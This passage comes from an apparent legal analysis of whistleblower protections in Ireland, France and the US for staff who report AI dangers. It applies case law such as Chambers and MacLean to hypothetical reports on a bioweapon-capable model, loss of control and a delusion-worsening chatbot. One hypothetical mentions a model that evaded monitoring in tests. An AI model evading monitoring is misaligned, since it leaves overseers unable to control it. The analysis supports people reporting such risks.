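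Phelan rejected this reading in the High Court. If a general duty of safety were enough, the exclusion would cancel out the health or safety category. She held that "function" means a public law role or at least an official role under a particular contractual obligation. Her examples were police officers who report crimes by members of the public and tax inspectors who find wrongdoing during an audit. She also doubted that a relevant wrongdoing had to be the employer's own, but did not decide the point. The council had not contested the appeal, so she heard argument from only one side.

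Even on this narrow reading, the first half of the exclusion might well apply to a safety researcher, because a contract that requires testing models for dangerous capabilities looks like a "particular contractual obligation" to detect them. The researcher's protection would then depend on the exception for the employer's own acts and omissions.

In most cases the exception should be enough, because the developer trained the model, decides whether to release it and chooses its safeguards. The matter need only *involve* an act or omission, so although the developer might object that a model's unexpected behaviour is not its own act, selling the model or failing to fix it would surely count. Phelan also held that courts should read the exclusion narrowly because it limits protection.

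Protection is weaker when the danger comes from someone other than the employer. For example, an analyst whose job at a developer is to detect criminal misuse might report that a user is planning an attack. If the company has ignored earlier warnings, the Act covers the report because of that omission, but if the company has done everything it reasonably could, the exclusion may apply.

Outside testers have a similar problem. An employee of a Dublin testing firm may want to warn a regulator that a client's model is dangerous. The exclusion could apply because detecting such dangers is the firm's function and the firm itself may have done nothing wrong. The employee could argue that the firm's failure to alert the authorities is an omission, but that argument is weaker if the firm promptly reported its results to the client. The exclusion makes little sense here, since a private testing firm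 lacks the powers that police officers and tax inspectors have to act on their findings. The Directive contains no such exclusion, so the tester would be in a stronger position if the danger also involved a breach of EU law that the Directive covers.

### France: a threat to the general interest

France's general whistleblower law is part of Sapin II, a 2016 anti-corruption statute. The original definition, which *L'enquête consécutive à une alerte* (2022) reproduces, covered crimes, serious and obvious violations of law, and serious threats or harm to the general interest. Whistleblowers had to act disinterestedly and in good faith.

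Parliament rewrote the definition in 2022. *LOI n° 2022-401 du 21 mars 2022* (Journal officiel, 2022) covers information about a crime, a violation of law or "une menace ou un préjudice pour l'intérêt général" (a threat or harm to the general interest), and no longer requires the threat or harm to be serious. The Senate's law committee had wanted to keep a seriousness condition for reports outside the Directive's scope. Its rapporteur, Di Folco (2021), explained that the committee feared more damage to reputations and protected secrets because the bill made it easier to report outside the company.

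Since the French definition lists threats and harm separately from crimes and violations, it most naturally covers lawful conduct. It is also much wider than the Irish health or safety category. Misinformation and entrenched inequality, two of the concerns in the Right to Warn letter, could plausibly threaten the general interest even if they endanger nobody's health. But article 6 does not define the general interest, so an employee has to guess how a judge would interpret it. A danger to one colleague would easily qualify under Irish law but might not be general enough under French law.

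The whistleblower must act in good faith and without direct payment. Someone who did not learn the information through work must have personal knowledge of it. The law excludes information covered by national defence secrecy, medical secrecy, lawyers' professional secrecy and the secrecy of judicial deliberations and investigations. An AI developer that works with the government to test models for weapons risks may hold some results that are defence secrets, and its staff could not rely on this law to disclose them.

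In France, whistleblowers can report inside the company or go straight to an outside authority. A decree lists the specialised authorities, but an employee who doesn't know which one deals with AI can write to the *Défenseur des droits*, an independent public official who directs reports to the right body. Ireland's Protected Disclosures Commissioner is a partial equivalent. According to the Department of Public Expenditure & Reform's *Protected Disclosures Act 2014* (2022), the Commissioner is a "recipient of last resort" for certain reports under the amended Act. Both arrangements should make it easier to report an AI danger that no regulator has been assigned.

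French law protects public disclosure, including to the press, in several situations:

- The whistleblower has already reported to an outside authority, which did not take appropriate action in time.
- An outside report would risk retaliation or could not fix the problem, for example because someone might destroy the evidence.
- There is a grave and imminent danger.
- The information came from work and concerns an imminent or obvious danger to the general interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible harm.

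If the disclosure would harm national defence or security, only the first of these applies.

The rest of the French law suits AI staff unusually well. It covers former employees, job applicants, shareholders and outside contractors, so a freelance tester can qualify. It protects non-profit organisations that help whistleblowers, whereas the Directive protects only individual helpers. Once an employee presents facts suggesting that they made a qualifying report, the employer must prove that the challenged decision was justified. The Labour Code now specifically forbids employers from retaliating through the distribution of shares, which is close to what OpenAI threatened in Kokotajlo's case.

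### *Halet v Luxembourg*

Whistleblowers in both countries may also be able to rely on the right to freedom of expression in Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds Britain. A court convicted and fined Raphaël Halet, who worked for the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg, for disclosing fourteen tax returns of multinational companies and two covering letters. In February 2023 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights decided by twelve votes to five that the conviction violated Article 10, according to the Court's *Violation of a whistle-blower’s freedom of expression* (2023).

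In the full judgment, available on the legal database BAILII, the court said that protection may cover whistleblowers who report conduct that is legal but "reprehensible". It might also cover those who disclose some information, particularly about the work of public authorities, that starts a public debate about whether the public interest is being harmed. Reports can also concern private companies. The public interest generally carries most weight when the conduct is unlawful, less when it is merely reprehensible and least when people disagree about whether it is harmful.

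This protection is less predictable than a statute. Courts weigh six factors: the other channels available, the public interest, the authenticity of the information, the damage to the employer, the whistleblower's good faith and the severity of the penalty. Employees are normally expected to report internally first, but the court accepts that they may go outside the organisation when the information concerns the very essence of the employer's business. An employee who thinks an AI developer's whole approach to training is dangerous could argue that this exception applies.

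### The three test reports in Dublin and Paris

Report A, about the model that helps untrained users with a dangerous pathogen, should qualify in both Ireland and France. In Ireland, the test results and the release date support a reasonable belief that people are likely to be endangered. As in Britain, it is unclear how likely the danger must be, but the presumption in the employee's favour helps. The "function" exclusion should not apply even if the employee's job was to run the tests, because the company itself dropped the safeguard and plans the release.

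In Paris, the threat to the general interest is clear, and the employee could go directly to an outside authority. The approaching release might also justify going to the press. But the company could argue that publishing details of a biological weapons risk harms national security, in which case the employee would have had to report to an outside authority first. Publishing the dangerous instructions would be a mistake either way, because French law removes civil liability only if the whistleblower had reasonable grounds to believe that disclosing *all* of the information was necessary.

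An employee making Report B, which warns that current training methods will eventually produce uncontrollable AI, is better protected in Paris. The French definition covers threats, which concern the future, and sets no minimum probability. Reporting internally could be a difficulty, because internal reports must concern facts that have occurred or are very likely to occur in the company, but the employee can answer that the company already uses these training methods. Going straight to the press would be much riskier, since a danger that experts dispute is hard to call obvious or imminent.

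The word "likely" causes the same difficulty for Report B in Dublin as in London. The employee should also write about the company's own models and training. If the employee is a researcher whose job is to study loss of control, the "function" exclusion might remove protection from the parts of an industry-wide report that cover rival companies' methods, because those parts involve no act or omission by the employer.

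Report C, about the chatbot that worsens delusions, fits the Irish Act best. The chatbot is already harming users' health, and harm to one user is enough. The "function" exclusion should not apply, because the company decided to keep offering the chatbot. An employee in Paris would have to show that harm to a small share of users affects the general interest, which should not be difficult if the chatbot has millions of users. The employee should report the company's statistics and leave out any patient records obtained from doctors, because the French law would not protect the disclosure of records covered by medical secrecy.

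## United States federal employees: the "substantial and specific danger" test

Since 1978, US law has protected federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger". British workers gained similar protection two decades later. The US protection covers most government scientists who test AI developers' models, such as those at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but not anyone who works for a private AI developer. Congress reused the wording for contractors' employees, New York adopted it for private-sector workers, and several AI bills contain versions of it. The rulings on federal employees are the best guide to what the phrase means.

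### The statute and its origin

Section 2302(b)(8) of Title 5 of the U.S. Code forbids officials to punish employees or job applicants for disclosing information that they reasonably believe is evidence of any of the following:

- a violation of any law, rule or regulation;
- abuse of authority;
- gross mismanagement, or gross waste of public money;
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

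The first item is a breach category and the last is a danger category. An employee needs only one of them.

The list dates from the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, which created the first statutory protections for federal whistleblowers, according to Whitaker and Schmerling's *Whistleblower Protections for Federal Employees*. A Senate committee report on the bill gave two examples that courts still quote. An Environmental Protection Agency employee who complains that the agency isn't doing enough for the environment would not be protected, but a Nuclear Regulatory Commission engineer who alleges that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate would be. The engineer example doesn't mention a broken rule or an accident.

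Courts and agencies then read exceptions into the law. Congress responded in the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 by protecting "any" qualifying disclosure instead of "a" disclosure, according to a congressional text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists.

An employee's belief is reasonable if a "disinterested observer" who knew what the employee knew or could easily have found out could reasonably reach the same conclusion. The employee's expertise can help show that the belief is reasonable, but the observer need not be a fellow expert.

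US law is simpler than Britain's about who can receive a disclosure. Federal employees can make lawful disclosures "to anyone", as EPA (2023) told its staff, including journalists. An employee who goes to the press doesn't first have to report internally or show that the danger is exceptionally serious. The law restricts who can receive a disclosure only when it contains secret information.

### What each side must prove

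An employee who suffers retaliation usually complains first to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that investigates such cases. The employee can then appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which does much the same job as a British employment tribunal, and after that to a federal appeals court, usually the Federal Circuit.

The employee must prove, on the balance of probabilities, that they made a protected disclosure and that it contributed to a *personnel action*, such as a dismissal, a transfer, a poor appraisal or an order to undergo psychiatric testing. Circumstantial evidence is often enough to show the connection, for example that the official who took the action knew about the disclosure and acted soon afterwards.

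The agency then loses unless it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the disclosure. Senator Levin, a sponsor of the 1989 Act, justified this heavy burden by pointing out that the agency "controls most of the cards". It writes the documents, employs the witnesses and holds the records of how it treated other people. This two-step rule is much easier on whistleblowers than the British "main reason" test, and Ganz and Koch recommend it for AI staff.

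Agencies can still win at this stage. In June 2025, the Federal Circuit upheld a finding that EPA would have fired a whistleblower anyway (Kim, 2025, *Fed. Circ. Backs EPA's Firing Of 'Disruptive' Whistleblower*). The court accepted that EPA had a significant motive to retaliate, but there was evidence that the employee had been rude and disruptive towards colleagues.

### The police chief and the newspaper: *Chambers*

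The leading case on the danger category concerns Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police in 2003. The force patrols parks, monuments and parkways in and around Washington. After the White House budget office decided not to seek more money for the force, Chambers told a *Washington Post* reporter on 20 November that it was short of officers and that the public was less safe as a result.

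The newspaper published its article on 2 December. The same day, Chambers emailed similar warnings to a staff member of the House of Representatives who worked on the department's budget. Three days later her supervisor put her on leave. The Interior Department dismissed her in July 2004 on six charges of misconduct, several of which concerned what she had told the reporter and the staff member.

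The Board upheld the dismissal in 2006. It treated her warnings as a policy disagreement, which it would protect only if the legitimacy of the policy was "not debatable among reasonable people". Reasonable people can debate nearly any police budget, so this test would have left most warnings about understaffing unprotected. It would do the same to warnings about AI, because experts disagree about most of the important questions.

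The Federal Circuit rejected the Board's test in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008). The Board had taken it from a case about gross mismanagement, which the statute lists separately from danger. A defensible decision can still put people in danger, and the Board should have asked whether Chambers had disclosed such a danger. Even Judge Mayer, who dissented in part, agreed that employees may disclose substantial and specific dangers created by legitimate policies.

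The court then set out three factors for deciding whether a danger is substantial and specific:

- *Likelihood.* A disclosure should not be protected if harm could result only under "speculative or improbable conditions".
- *Timing.* Harm that is likely soon counts for much more than harm that is likely only in the distant future.
- *Nature of the harm.* This means its potential consequences.

The statute requires the danger to be both substantial, which depends on the nature of the harm, and specific, which depends on its likelihood and timing. On this reading, a very large potential harm doesn't make up for a vague account of how or when it would happen. The *Chambers* factors therefore differ from an expected-value calculation, in which a small probability multiplied by an enormous number of deaths may justify urgent attention.

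The Board ruled against Chambers again on remand, and she appealed a second time. In *Chambers v. Department of Interior* (2010), the Federal Circuit found that at least one of her statements to the reporter qualified. Chambers had said that accidents were up on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, where often only two officers were on patrol, half the recommended number. The court reasoned that accidents are a serious danger, that the increase had already happened, and that she had identified the cause. It also noted her expertise in public safety.

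Chambers also argued that her remark about having asked for $8 million more for the next year was part of her overall warning, because the lack of money caused the shortage of officers. The court held that the figure itself disclosed no danger. Protection can therefore differ between statements in the same interview.

The Board reviewed the remaining statements in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2011). The table combines its conclusions with those of the Federal Circuit.

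| What Chambers said | Protected? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents had increased on a parkway with half the recommended patrol | Yes | The harm had happened and she gave its cause |
| Drug dealers were returning to small parks after officers moved to guard monuments | Yes | The harm had happened and she gave its cause |
| Officers on another parkway had to ignore drunk drivers, because an arrest would take both of them off the road | Yes | The danger already existed and she gave its cause |
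| Officers worked 12-hour shifts with few bathroom breaks | No | She gave no example of a resulting danger to the public |
| Her "greatest fear" was that a visitor or employee would come to harm or die | No | Too vague, with no specific facts to support it |
| The staffing crisis would "almost surely" cost lives or destroy a monument | No | Too speculative, with no facts by which to judge the prediction |
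| She had asked for $8 million more | No | A budget figure is not a danger |

The Board did not protect her most alarming statements, but it protected the ones about accidents, drugs and drunk drivers. It also protected some general remarks, such as her reference to "declining safety in parks", because more detailed statements on the same subject supported them. It added that staffing might fall low enough that one could reasonably predict deaths, but that nothing she said indicated that it had.

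Chambers won, and the Board ordered the department to reinstate her with back pay just over seven years after the article. The department had not acted on her alleged insubordination in the summer of 2003 until the article appeared, and it produced no evidence that it had treated other employees the same way. The official who dismissed her had also testified that he relied on three charges together, and the Federal Circuit had since thrown out one of them.

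### What a specific danger looks like

In its 2010 decision, the Federal Circuit cited four cases and noted that employees who won their cases had described either harm that had already happened or detailed circumstances that made harm likely soon.

Two of the cases involved existing harm. In *Wojcicki* (1996), an Air Force employee reported that sandblasting had made him cough up blood and was exposing other workers to similar hazards. In *Woodworth* (2007), a Navy employee reported that people who took missiles apart were exposed to toxic residue, and that he had skin, eye and nose irritation and many sinus infections.

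The other two cases are more useful to AI evaluators because the employees warned about future dangers. The employee in *Johnston* (2008) worked for an agency that transported nuclear weapons. She objected to a proposal to give responsibility for safety management to people without the right education or experience, and detailed the risks of the agency's training exercises. In *Braga* (1992), a designer of body armour disclosed that real anti-personnel mines were far more powerful than the threat the Army had told him to design for, so soldiers who relied on the armour would be in grave danger.

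Neither warning depended on an accident having happened. Johnston and Braga each identified a particular safeguard, explained why it was inadequate and said who would be exposed if it failed. An evaluator could do the same for an AI model's safeguards. Johnston was also objecting to a proposed policy, which shows that a policy dispute can reveal a danger.

*Johnston* and *Woodworth* are weaker precedents than they look, because they decided only that the allegations were good enough for the Board to hear, and the employees still had to prove them.

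### Dangers too remote or vague

Agencies are likely to cite *Herman v. Department of Justice* (1999; reproduced in the legal database Go Syfert) against a warning about future danger. Richard Herman was the chief psychologist at a federal prison camp in Florida. The camp had no suicide watch room but could use one at a nearby military hospital under an informal agreement. Herman wrote a memo urging the camp to put the agreement in writing or build its own room.

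The Federal Circuit held that Herman had disclosed no substantial and specific danger. He did not say that the hospital's room was inadequate or that the hospital had ever refused a prisoner. He worried that someone might "drop the ball". GovExec's *Legal Briefs* (1999), a column for federal managers, called the harm too speculative.

The 2008 *Chambers* decision cited *Herman* for the proposition that reporting a danger "only potentially arising in the future" is not protected. Taken literally, this would exclude the nuclear engineer in the Senate report, whose reactor had not failed. The better reading is that future dangers can qualify if they are likely and reasonably close in time, since otherwise the timing factor would have no purpose. *Herman* remains influential, and federal appeals courts cited it in at least two whistleblower cases in 2025, though for more general points.

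*Standley v. Merit Systems Protection Board* (2017) is a closer parallel to long-term AI risk. Vaughn Standley, a Department of Energy engineer, worked on satellite sensors that detect nuclear explosions. He told his supervisor that the government needed to field a new version of one sensor, and the supervisor considered cutting its funding. Standley later missed out on a promotion and claimed retaliation.

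He argued that losing the ability to detect nuclear explosions would endanger the public. The Board accepted that this loss could affect public safety, but said he had not alleged how much harm might result or how likely it was. He had shown only "a possibility occurring at an undefined point in the future". The Federal Circuit found no error, and the case ended without a hearing.

*Standley* is not binding precedent, and Standley represented himself and did not challenge the Board's findings on likelihood. A better-prepared employee might have made a stronger case. Even so, the case shows that the potential scale of a disaster does little to help an employee who can't say when or how it might happen.

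The danger in *Etzel v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), another non-binding decision, was neither remote nor in doubt. Ruth Etzel, a paediatrician, ran EPA's children's health office and helped prepare a federal strategy on lead poisoning. In October 2018 she said on television that the strategy had stalled, that the government did not intend to take serious action and that "our kids will continue to be poisoned".

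The Federal Circuit accepted that the harm to children was substantial, but it found her remarks too general. She had identified the victims and the poison, but no specific action that the government should have taken. The court considered her remarks more specific than the Senate report's example of a complaint about the environment, but less specific than its example of a complaint about a particular reactor's cooling system.

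This standard seems demanding for a disclosure of danger, because children were already being exposed to lead and section 2302 does not require a whistleblower to propose a remedy. The ruling makes more sense if it requires whistleblowers to connect the danger to a particular decision or failure, as Chambers did when she linked accidents to a patrol of two officers. An AI evaluator who tells a television interviewer that the government is ignoring AI risk would probably lose for the same reason as Etzel, however serious the risk.

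### Policy disagreements after 2012

The Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012 wrote the distinction between policy and danger into section 2302. A "disclosure" no longer includes a communication about a lawful discretionary policy decision, unless the employee reasonably believes that it is evidence of one of the kinds of wrongdoing or danger listed in the section. So an employee who can show a substantial and specific danger is still protected, even if a lawful policy causes the danger. The Federal Circuit had decided essentially the same thing in 2008.

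Calling a warning a policy dispute still seems to influence judges, although in principle it should not help the agency. The court in *Standley* began by finding that decisions about the sensor were matters of policy, and the court in *Etzel* described Etzel's remarks as criticism of policy priorities. Both employees would have lost anyway because their warnings were not specific enough. But the decisions suggest that an evaluator should describe the hazard first and keep criticism of the agency's priorities out of the report.

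The 2012 Act made several other changes that would help AI evaluators:

- Employees don't lose protection because they told a supervisor, reported something already known, spoke without putting it in writing or had a bad motive.
- Enforcing a non-disclosure agreement can itself be a personnel action. Agencies' agreements must also state that they do not override the right to report a substantial and specific danger to an inspector general or the Special Counsel.
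- Employees can disclose censorship of scientific research or analysis if they reasonably believe that the censorship will cause a danger or one of the other listed problems. This could protect an evaluator whose manager suppresses alarming test results.

The Act also reversed a 2001 Federal Circuit ruling that reports employees make as part of their job were unprotected if they went through normal channels. That ruling would have left people whose job is to report on dangerous models unprotected when they used those channels. Employees whose principal function is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing must also show that the agency acted in reprisal. This condition is narrower than the Irish "function" exclusion and probably doesn't apply to model testers, because testing a product for hazards is different from investigating wrongdoing.

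### Secret information: *MacLean*

An employee who discloses information to the public or the press loses protection if a law specifically prohibits the disclosure, or if an executive order requires secrecy for national defence or foreign affairs. The Supreme Court interpreted the first exception in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015).

Robert MacLean was a federal air marshal. In July 2003 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) warned marshals about a possible hijacking plot, then cancelled overnight missions from Las Vegas, apparently to save money on hotels. MacLean thought this was dangerous and told a journalist. The agency reversed the decision after public criticism. In 2006, after learning that MacLean was the source, it fired him for disclosing sensitive security information, which its regulations forbade.

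The Supreme Court ruled seven to two that MacLean's disclosure was not "specifically prohibited by law". Congress had written "law, rule, or regulation" elsewhere in section 2302, so "law" on its own did not include regulations. A statute required the TSA to make rules about sensitive information, but left the agency to decide what to prohibit. The Court recognised that such disclosures might endanger the public, and said that Congress or the President could address the problem.

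*MacLean* prevents an agency from escaping the whistleblower law by declaring its AI test results confidential in a regulation or staff policy. The decision doesn't help an employee if the results are classified, and it doesn't settle what happens if they contain a company's trade secrets, as the results of testing an unreleased model often would. The Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute, forbids federal employees to disclose such information without legal authority, and the government would argue that this is a specific prohibition.

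Evaluators can avoid most of this difficulty by choosing a different recipient. The two secrecy exceptions do not apply to disclosures to the Special Counsel or an agency's inspector general. Employees can also give Congress unclassified information and some classified information. The Special Counsel can forward disclosures of danger to the head of the agency concerned.

### Which AI evaluators are covered

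Section 2302 covers most civil servants in executive agencies, which should include CAISI's staff. It excludes the FBI, the CIA, the National Security Agency and several other intelligence bodies. Separate rules protect many of their employees, but an evaluator who moved from CAISI to the National Security Agency to do similar work would lose section 2302's protections.

The statute also excludes jobs that the government classed as confidential or policy-making before it took the personnel action. Chambers ran a police force, but the Interior Department had never classed her job that way, so the exclusion did not apply to her. In a separate 2011 opinion, Board member Mary Rose called this an anomaly because agency heads are normally expected to support the administration's policies.

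This exclusion could soon affect many more people. In January 2025 President Trump revived a plan to reclassify career posts that influence policy, under the name Schedule Policy/Career, and the Office of Personnel Management issued a final rule in February 2026. Agencies must write their own rules protecting people in these posts from retaliation, but those employees cannot take a section 2302 claim to the Board. Someone who only tests models seems unlikely to be reclassified, but a senior scientist who also helps decide which models the government should worry about is a more plausible candidate.

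Protection is also limited when someone outside the government created the danger. The "disinterested observer" test refers to "the actions of the Government", but the dangers that AI evaluators find usually come from private companies. In *Covington v. Department of the Interior* (2023), the Board said that disclosures about outsiders' wrongdoing qualify only if they implicate the government's interests and good name. An evaluator should therefore explain what the government has done or failed to do, such as approving the model for official use or ignoring the test results.

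### The three test reports from a government evaluator

Section 2302 would not protect an employee of an AI developer who made any of the three test reports. Suppose instead that a CAISI scientist makes the reports to the agency's inspector general, and that CAISI's managers have seen the evidence and decided to do nothing.

Report A, about the model that helps untrained users with a dangerous pathogen, is strong on all three factors. The tests are evidence that harm is likely, release is three weeks away and the potential harm is mass death. The report resembles *Braga* because the scientist can compare the model's safeguards with the threat they need to stop. The agency's best argument is that nobody will be hurt unless a criminal decides to use the model. Judge Mayer made a similar point in *Chambers* when he dismissed the employee's fears about "hypothetical criminal actors". The scientist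 should answer with evidence about who would have access to the model and how much it would help them. The managers' inaction links the danger to the government.

Report B, the warning that current training methods will eventually produce AI systems nobody can control, is the weakest. The potential harm is extremely substantial, but the danger is not specific. The report names no model, event or date, "within some years" is the kind of timing that defeated Standley's claim, and experts dispute the likelihood. It also sounds like a criticism of government policy on AI. In Britain the employee would have to meet the "likely" requirement, but would not have to show that the danger was specific.

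The scientist could improve Report B by narrowing it. Suppose an agency plans to let a particular model run part of a power grid next spring, and the model has evaded monitoring in tests. A report about that plan would be more like *Johnston* because it would identify a safeguard, a reason to expect it to fail and a date. But it would no longer warn about the whole direction of AI development, and section 2302 probably doesn't protect that broader warning at all.

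Report C, about the chatbot that worsens delusions, may be the strongest on the three factors because the harm is already happening. Chambers needed only a reasonable belief that the smaller patrol had caused the increase in accidents. She didn't have to identify the victims or prove that the missing officers caused each crash. Company data linking the chatbot to worsening delusions could support a similar belief. It would be harder for the scientist to show what the government has to do with a commercial chatbot. The scientist would have a good argument if federal agencies were offering the chatbot to the public, and a weaker one if CAISI had only received the data and had no power to act on it.

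## Employees of United States government contractors

Two federal statutes apply the "substantial and specific danger" standard to private employers that receive government money. Section 4701 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which dates from 1986, covers contractors and grantees of the Defense Department and NASA. Section 4712 of Title 41 covers those of other agencies. Congress created it in 2013 as a four-year pilot and made it permanent in 2016.

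Several of the largest American AI developers sell to the Pentagon, so these statutes may already protect their employees when they report dangers, even though Congress did not write the provisions with AI staff in mind.

### What the statutes protect

Both statutes prohibit contractors, subcontractors and grantees from dismissing, demoting or otherwise discriminating against an employee for disclosing wrongdoing or danger. The employee must reasonably believe that the information disclosed is evidence of gross mismanagement of a federal contract or grant, gross waste of federal funds, an abuse of authority or violation of law related to a federal contract or grant, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

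Every item on this list except danger concerns the government's money or contracts, so an AI company's lawyers could argue that a danger counts only if it relates to the contract. If they are right, the statutes would protect an engineer who reports a fault in a military system, but probably not one who reports that the company's consumer chatbot is harming people.

### Whether the danger must relate to the contract

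The wording of section 4701 favours the employee because it does not expressly require a reported danger to relate to a contract. Two paragraphs, one for the Defense Department and one for NASA, cover mismanagement, waste, abuse and legal violations, and tie each item to that agency's contracts, grants or funds. Danger has its own paragraph, which reads in full: "A substantial and specific danger to public health or safety." Courts usually assume that Congress had a reason for using words in one provision and omitting them from the next, as the Supreme Court did in *MacLean* when it held that "law" did not include regulations.

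Section 4712 puts the whole list in one sentence, which makes it less obvious that the danger need not relate to a federal contract or grant. Danger comes just before the last item, "a violation of law, rule, or regulation related to a Federal contract" or grant, and an employer could argue that the closing words about a contract or grant apply to every item. But the items on mismanagement and abuse of authority already refer to a contract or grant, and those references would be redundant if the closing words covered the whole list.

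Employers have better arguments than this grammatical one. Congress wrote both statutes to protect people who help the government oversee its contractors, and a literal reading would protect reports about products the government has never bought. Under section 4712, complaints of retaliation also go to the inspector general of "the executive agency involved", which would be odd if the danger involved no agency. A court might also apply the rule from *Covington* that a federal employee's disclosure about an outsider must implicate the government's interests. But that rule is based partly on a reference to "the actions of the Government" in section 2302, and neither contractor statute contains those words.

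Members of Congress describe the law inconsistently. In July 2026 Representative Eric Burlison, who managed a House debate on a bill to amend both statutes, spoke of a danger "related to a contract or grant", according to the transcript on govinfo. The bill contained no such limit on danger. Judges give a remark in debate much less weight than the text of a statute, but an employer's lawyers could still quote it in the employer's defense.

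The better reading is that the danger does not have to relate to the contract, and this reading has stronger support under section 4701 than under section 4712. An employee who can truthfully connect the danger to government work should still do so, for example by noting that an agency uses the same model.

Neither statute's text requires the employee to work on the contract. Both protect "an employee of a contractor", and section 4701 defines a contractor as a person "awarded a contract with an agency". A company is legally a person, so one Pentagon contract should be enough to protect its whole staff, including teams that have never dealt with the government.

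Some employers describe the protection more narrowly than the statute does. *Enhancement of Employee Whistleblower Protection* (2019), a staff notice on the University of Maine System's website, is addressed to employees "working on" a federal contract or grant, although the statute it reprints has no such limit. A notice can't reduce anyone's legal rights, but people on other teams may conclude from it that they have none.

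### Whom the employee can tell

Contractors' employees have much less choice of recipient than federal employees, who can generally go to anyone. The statutes protect disclosures only to:

- a member of Congress or a representative of a congressional committee;
- an inspector general;
- the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress;
- a federal employee responsible for overseeing or managing the contract (or, under section 4712, the grant) at the relevant agency;
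- an authorised official of the Justice Department or another law enforcement agency;
- a court or grand jury;
- a manager or other employee of the company who is responsible for investigating, discovering or addressing misconduct.

These statutes do not protect disclosures to the press, however grave the danger. Police chief Teresa Chambers would have had no protection under them for what she told the *Washington Post*. CAISI is not on the list of recipients either, so disclosures to its scientists are protected only if the scientists oversee the contract or fit another entry on the list. The independent expert body proposed in the Right to Warn letter would not qualify.

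The entry for the company's own staff covers only those responsible for dealing with misconduct, so an AI researcher could report a danger to a colleague and not be protected. Most people first raise a concern with their team leader, but a team leader who only directs research may not have that responsibility. Even a safety team might fall outside the entry if its job is only to evaluate models. It would be safer to send the same report to the compliance or legal department as well.

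Reporting a danger to Congress may also have become more difficult. An executive order of November 2026 requires contractors to report congressional requests and withhold what the administration considers privileged, or risk losing their contracts, according to Wakeman's *Trump exec order pushes White House as gatekeeper between contractors and Congress* (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so sections 4701 and 4712 should still protect an employee who contacts a member of Congress, but the employer now has more reason to object.

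### Complaints and remedies

An employee who suffers retaliation has three years to complain to an inspector general, an official who investigates wrongdoing in a government agency and its programmes. Complaints under section 4701 go to the inspector general of the Defense Department or NASA. The inspector general must investigate unless the complaint is frivolous, does not allege anything the statute forbids, or has already been dealt with in another proceeding. The investigation should take at most 180 days, or 360 if the employee agrees to an extension.

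The head of the agency then has 30 days to decide. The agency can order the company to stop the retaliation, reinstate the employee with back pay and other compensation, and pay the employee's legal costs. The agency is also the company's customer, and may not welcome a report that a product it has bought is dangerous.

If the agency refuses relief, or has made no order within 210 days of the complaint, the employee can sue the company in a federal district court, which considers the case afresh. The 210-day limit is longer if the employee agreed to extend the investigation. The employee has two years to sue. Either side can ask for a jury, and the court can consider the inspector general's findings as evidence.

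The two-step burden of proof is the same as for federal employees.

### Arbitration

Under both contractor statutes, no agreement, policy or condition of employment can waive the employee's "rights and remedies", so a confidentiality agreement can't remove the protection for a report to an inspector general. Many American employers also require new staff to agree to take any future dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The statutes' waiver clause does not mention arbitration, and an employer can argue that such an agreement waives nothing because it only changes where the claim is heard.

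The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, accepted this kind of argument in *Robertson v. Intratek Computer* (2020). Robertson claimed that his employer, which supplied computer services to the Department of Veterans Affairs, had retaliated against him for whistleblowing. The court held that section 4712 did not override his arbitration agreement. Courts in California, where most of the leading AI developers are based, do not have to follow that decision, but an employer there would probably cite it.

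### Intelligence work and classified information

Neither statute applies to the intelligence agencies. The statutes also do not protect employees of those agencies' contractors when they disclose information that relates to an intelligence agency's activities or that they discovered while providing services to one.

Two employees of the same AI developer could therefore find the same fault in the same model and have different rights. Neither statute would cover an employee who found it while adapting the model for the National Security Agency, but both would cover a colleague who found it in routine testing before a commercial release, as long as the colleague's report did not relate to an intelligence agency's use of the model.

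A contract for classified work is not necessarily an intelligence contract, since much of the Defense Department uses classified systems without being part of the intelligence community. But section 4712 expressly gives employees no new right to disclose classified information, and they must report a classified danger to someone cleared to receive the information.

### Which AI developers are contractors

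In 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. The four were Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to use AI on its classified networks.

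It left out Anthropic, which is in a dispute with the department over restrictions on military uses of its models. An Anthropic employee would need to show that the company still has a federal contract, subcontract or grant. The text doesn't specify whether the employer must be a contractor when the employee makes the report, when it retaliates, or both. Meta is on neither list, so its staff would need to find some other federal award.

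Employees of a company with a large federal award may still not be covered. The Defense Department's 2025 award to OpenAI went to a subsidiary, OpenAI Public Sector LLC. If a researcher works for another OpenAI company, OpenAI could argue that the researcher is not an employee of the contractor. The researcher might reply that the companies operate as one employer, or that the researcher's own company is a subcontractor because it supplies the model.

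The same award was an "other transaction" agreement, which is exempt from many procurement rules. Section 4701 defines a contract as one "awarded by the head of an agency". An other transaction agreement is a contract in the everyday sense, but an employer could argue that Congress meant only ordinary procurement contracts.

A voluntary agreement to let CAISI test a model probably doesn't make a developer a contractor, because the government buys nothing and awards no grant. Coverage under both statutes depends on government spending, not on how dangerous a company's models are, so a start-up with no federal money could train a very dangerous model without being covered by either.

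Vincent describes a bill introduced by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand that would require companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million to report security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours, and material vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days. If the bill passed, an employee whose company hid such behaviour could report a violation of law related to a contract and would not need the danger category.

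### S. 4631: the bill to expand contractor protections

On 21 May 2026 the Senate passed S. 4631, the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act, without opposition. The table compares current law with the text the Senate passed, as printed in the Congressional Record (2026).

| Subject | Current law | S. 4631 as the Senate passed it |
|---|---|---|
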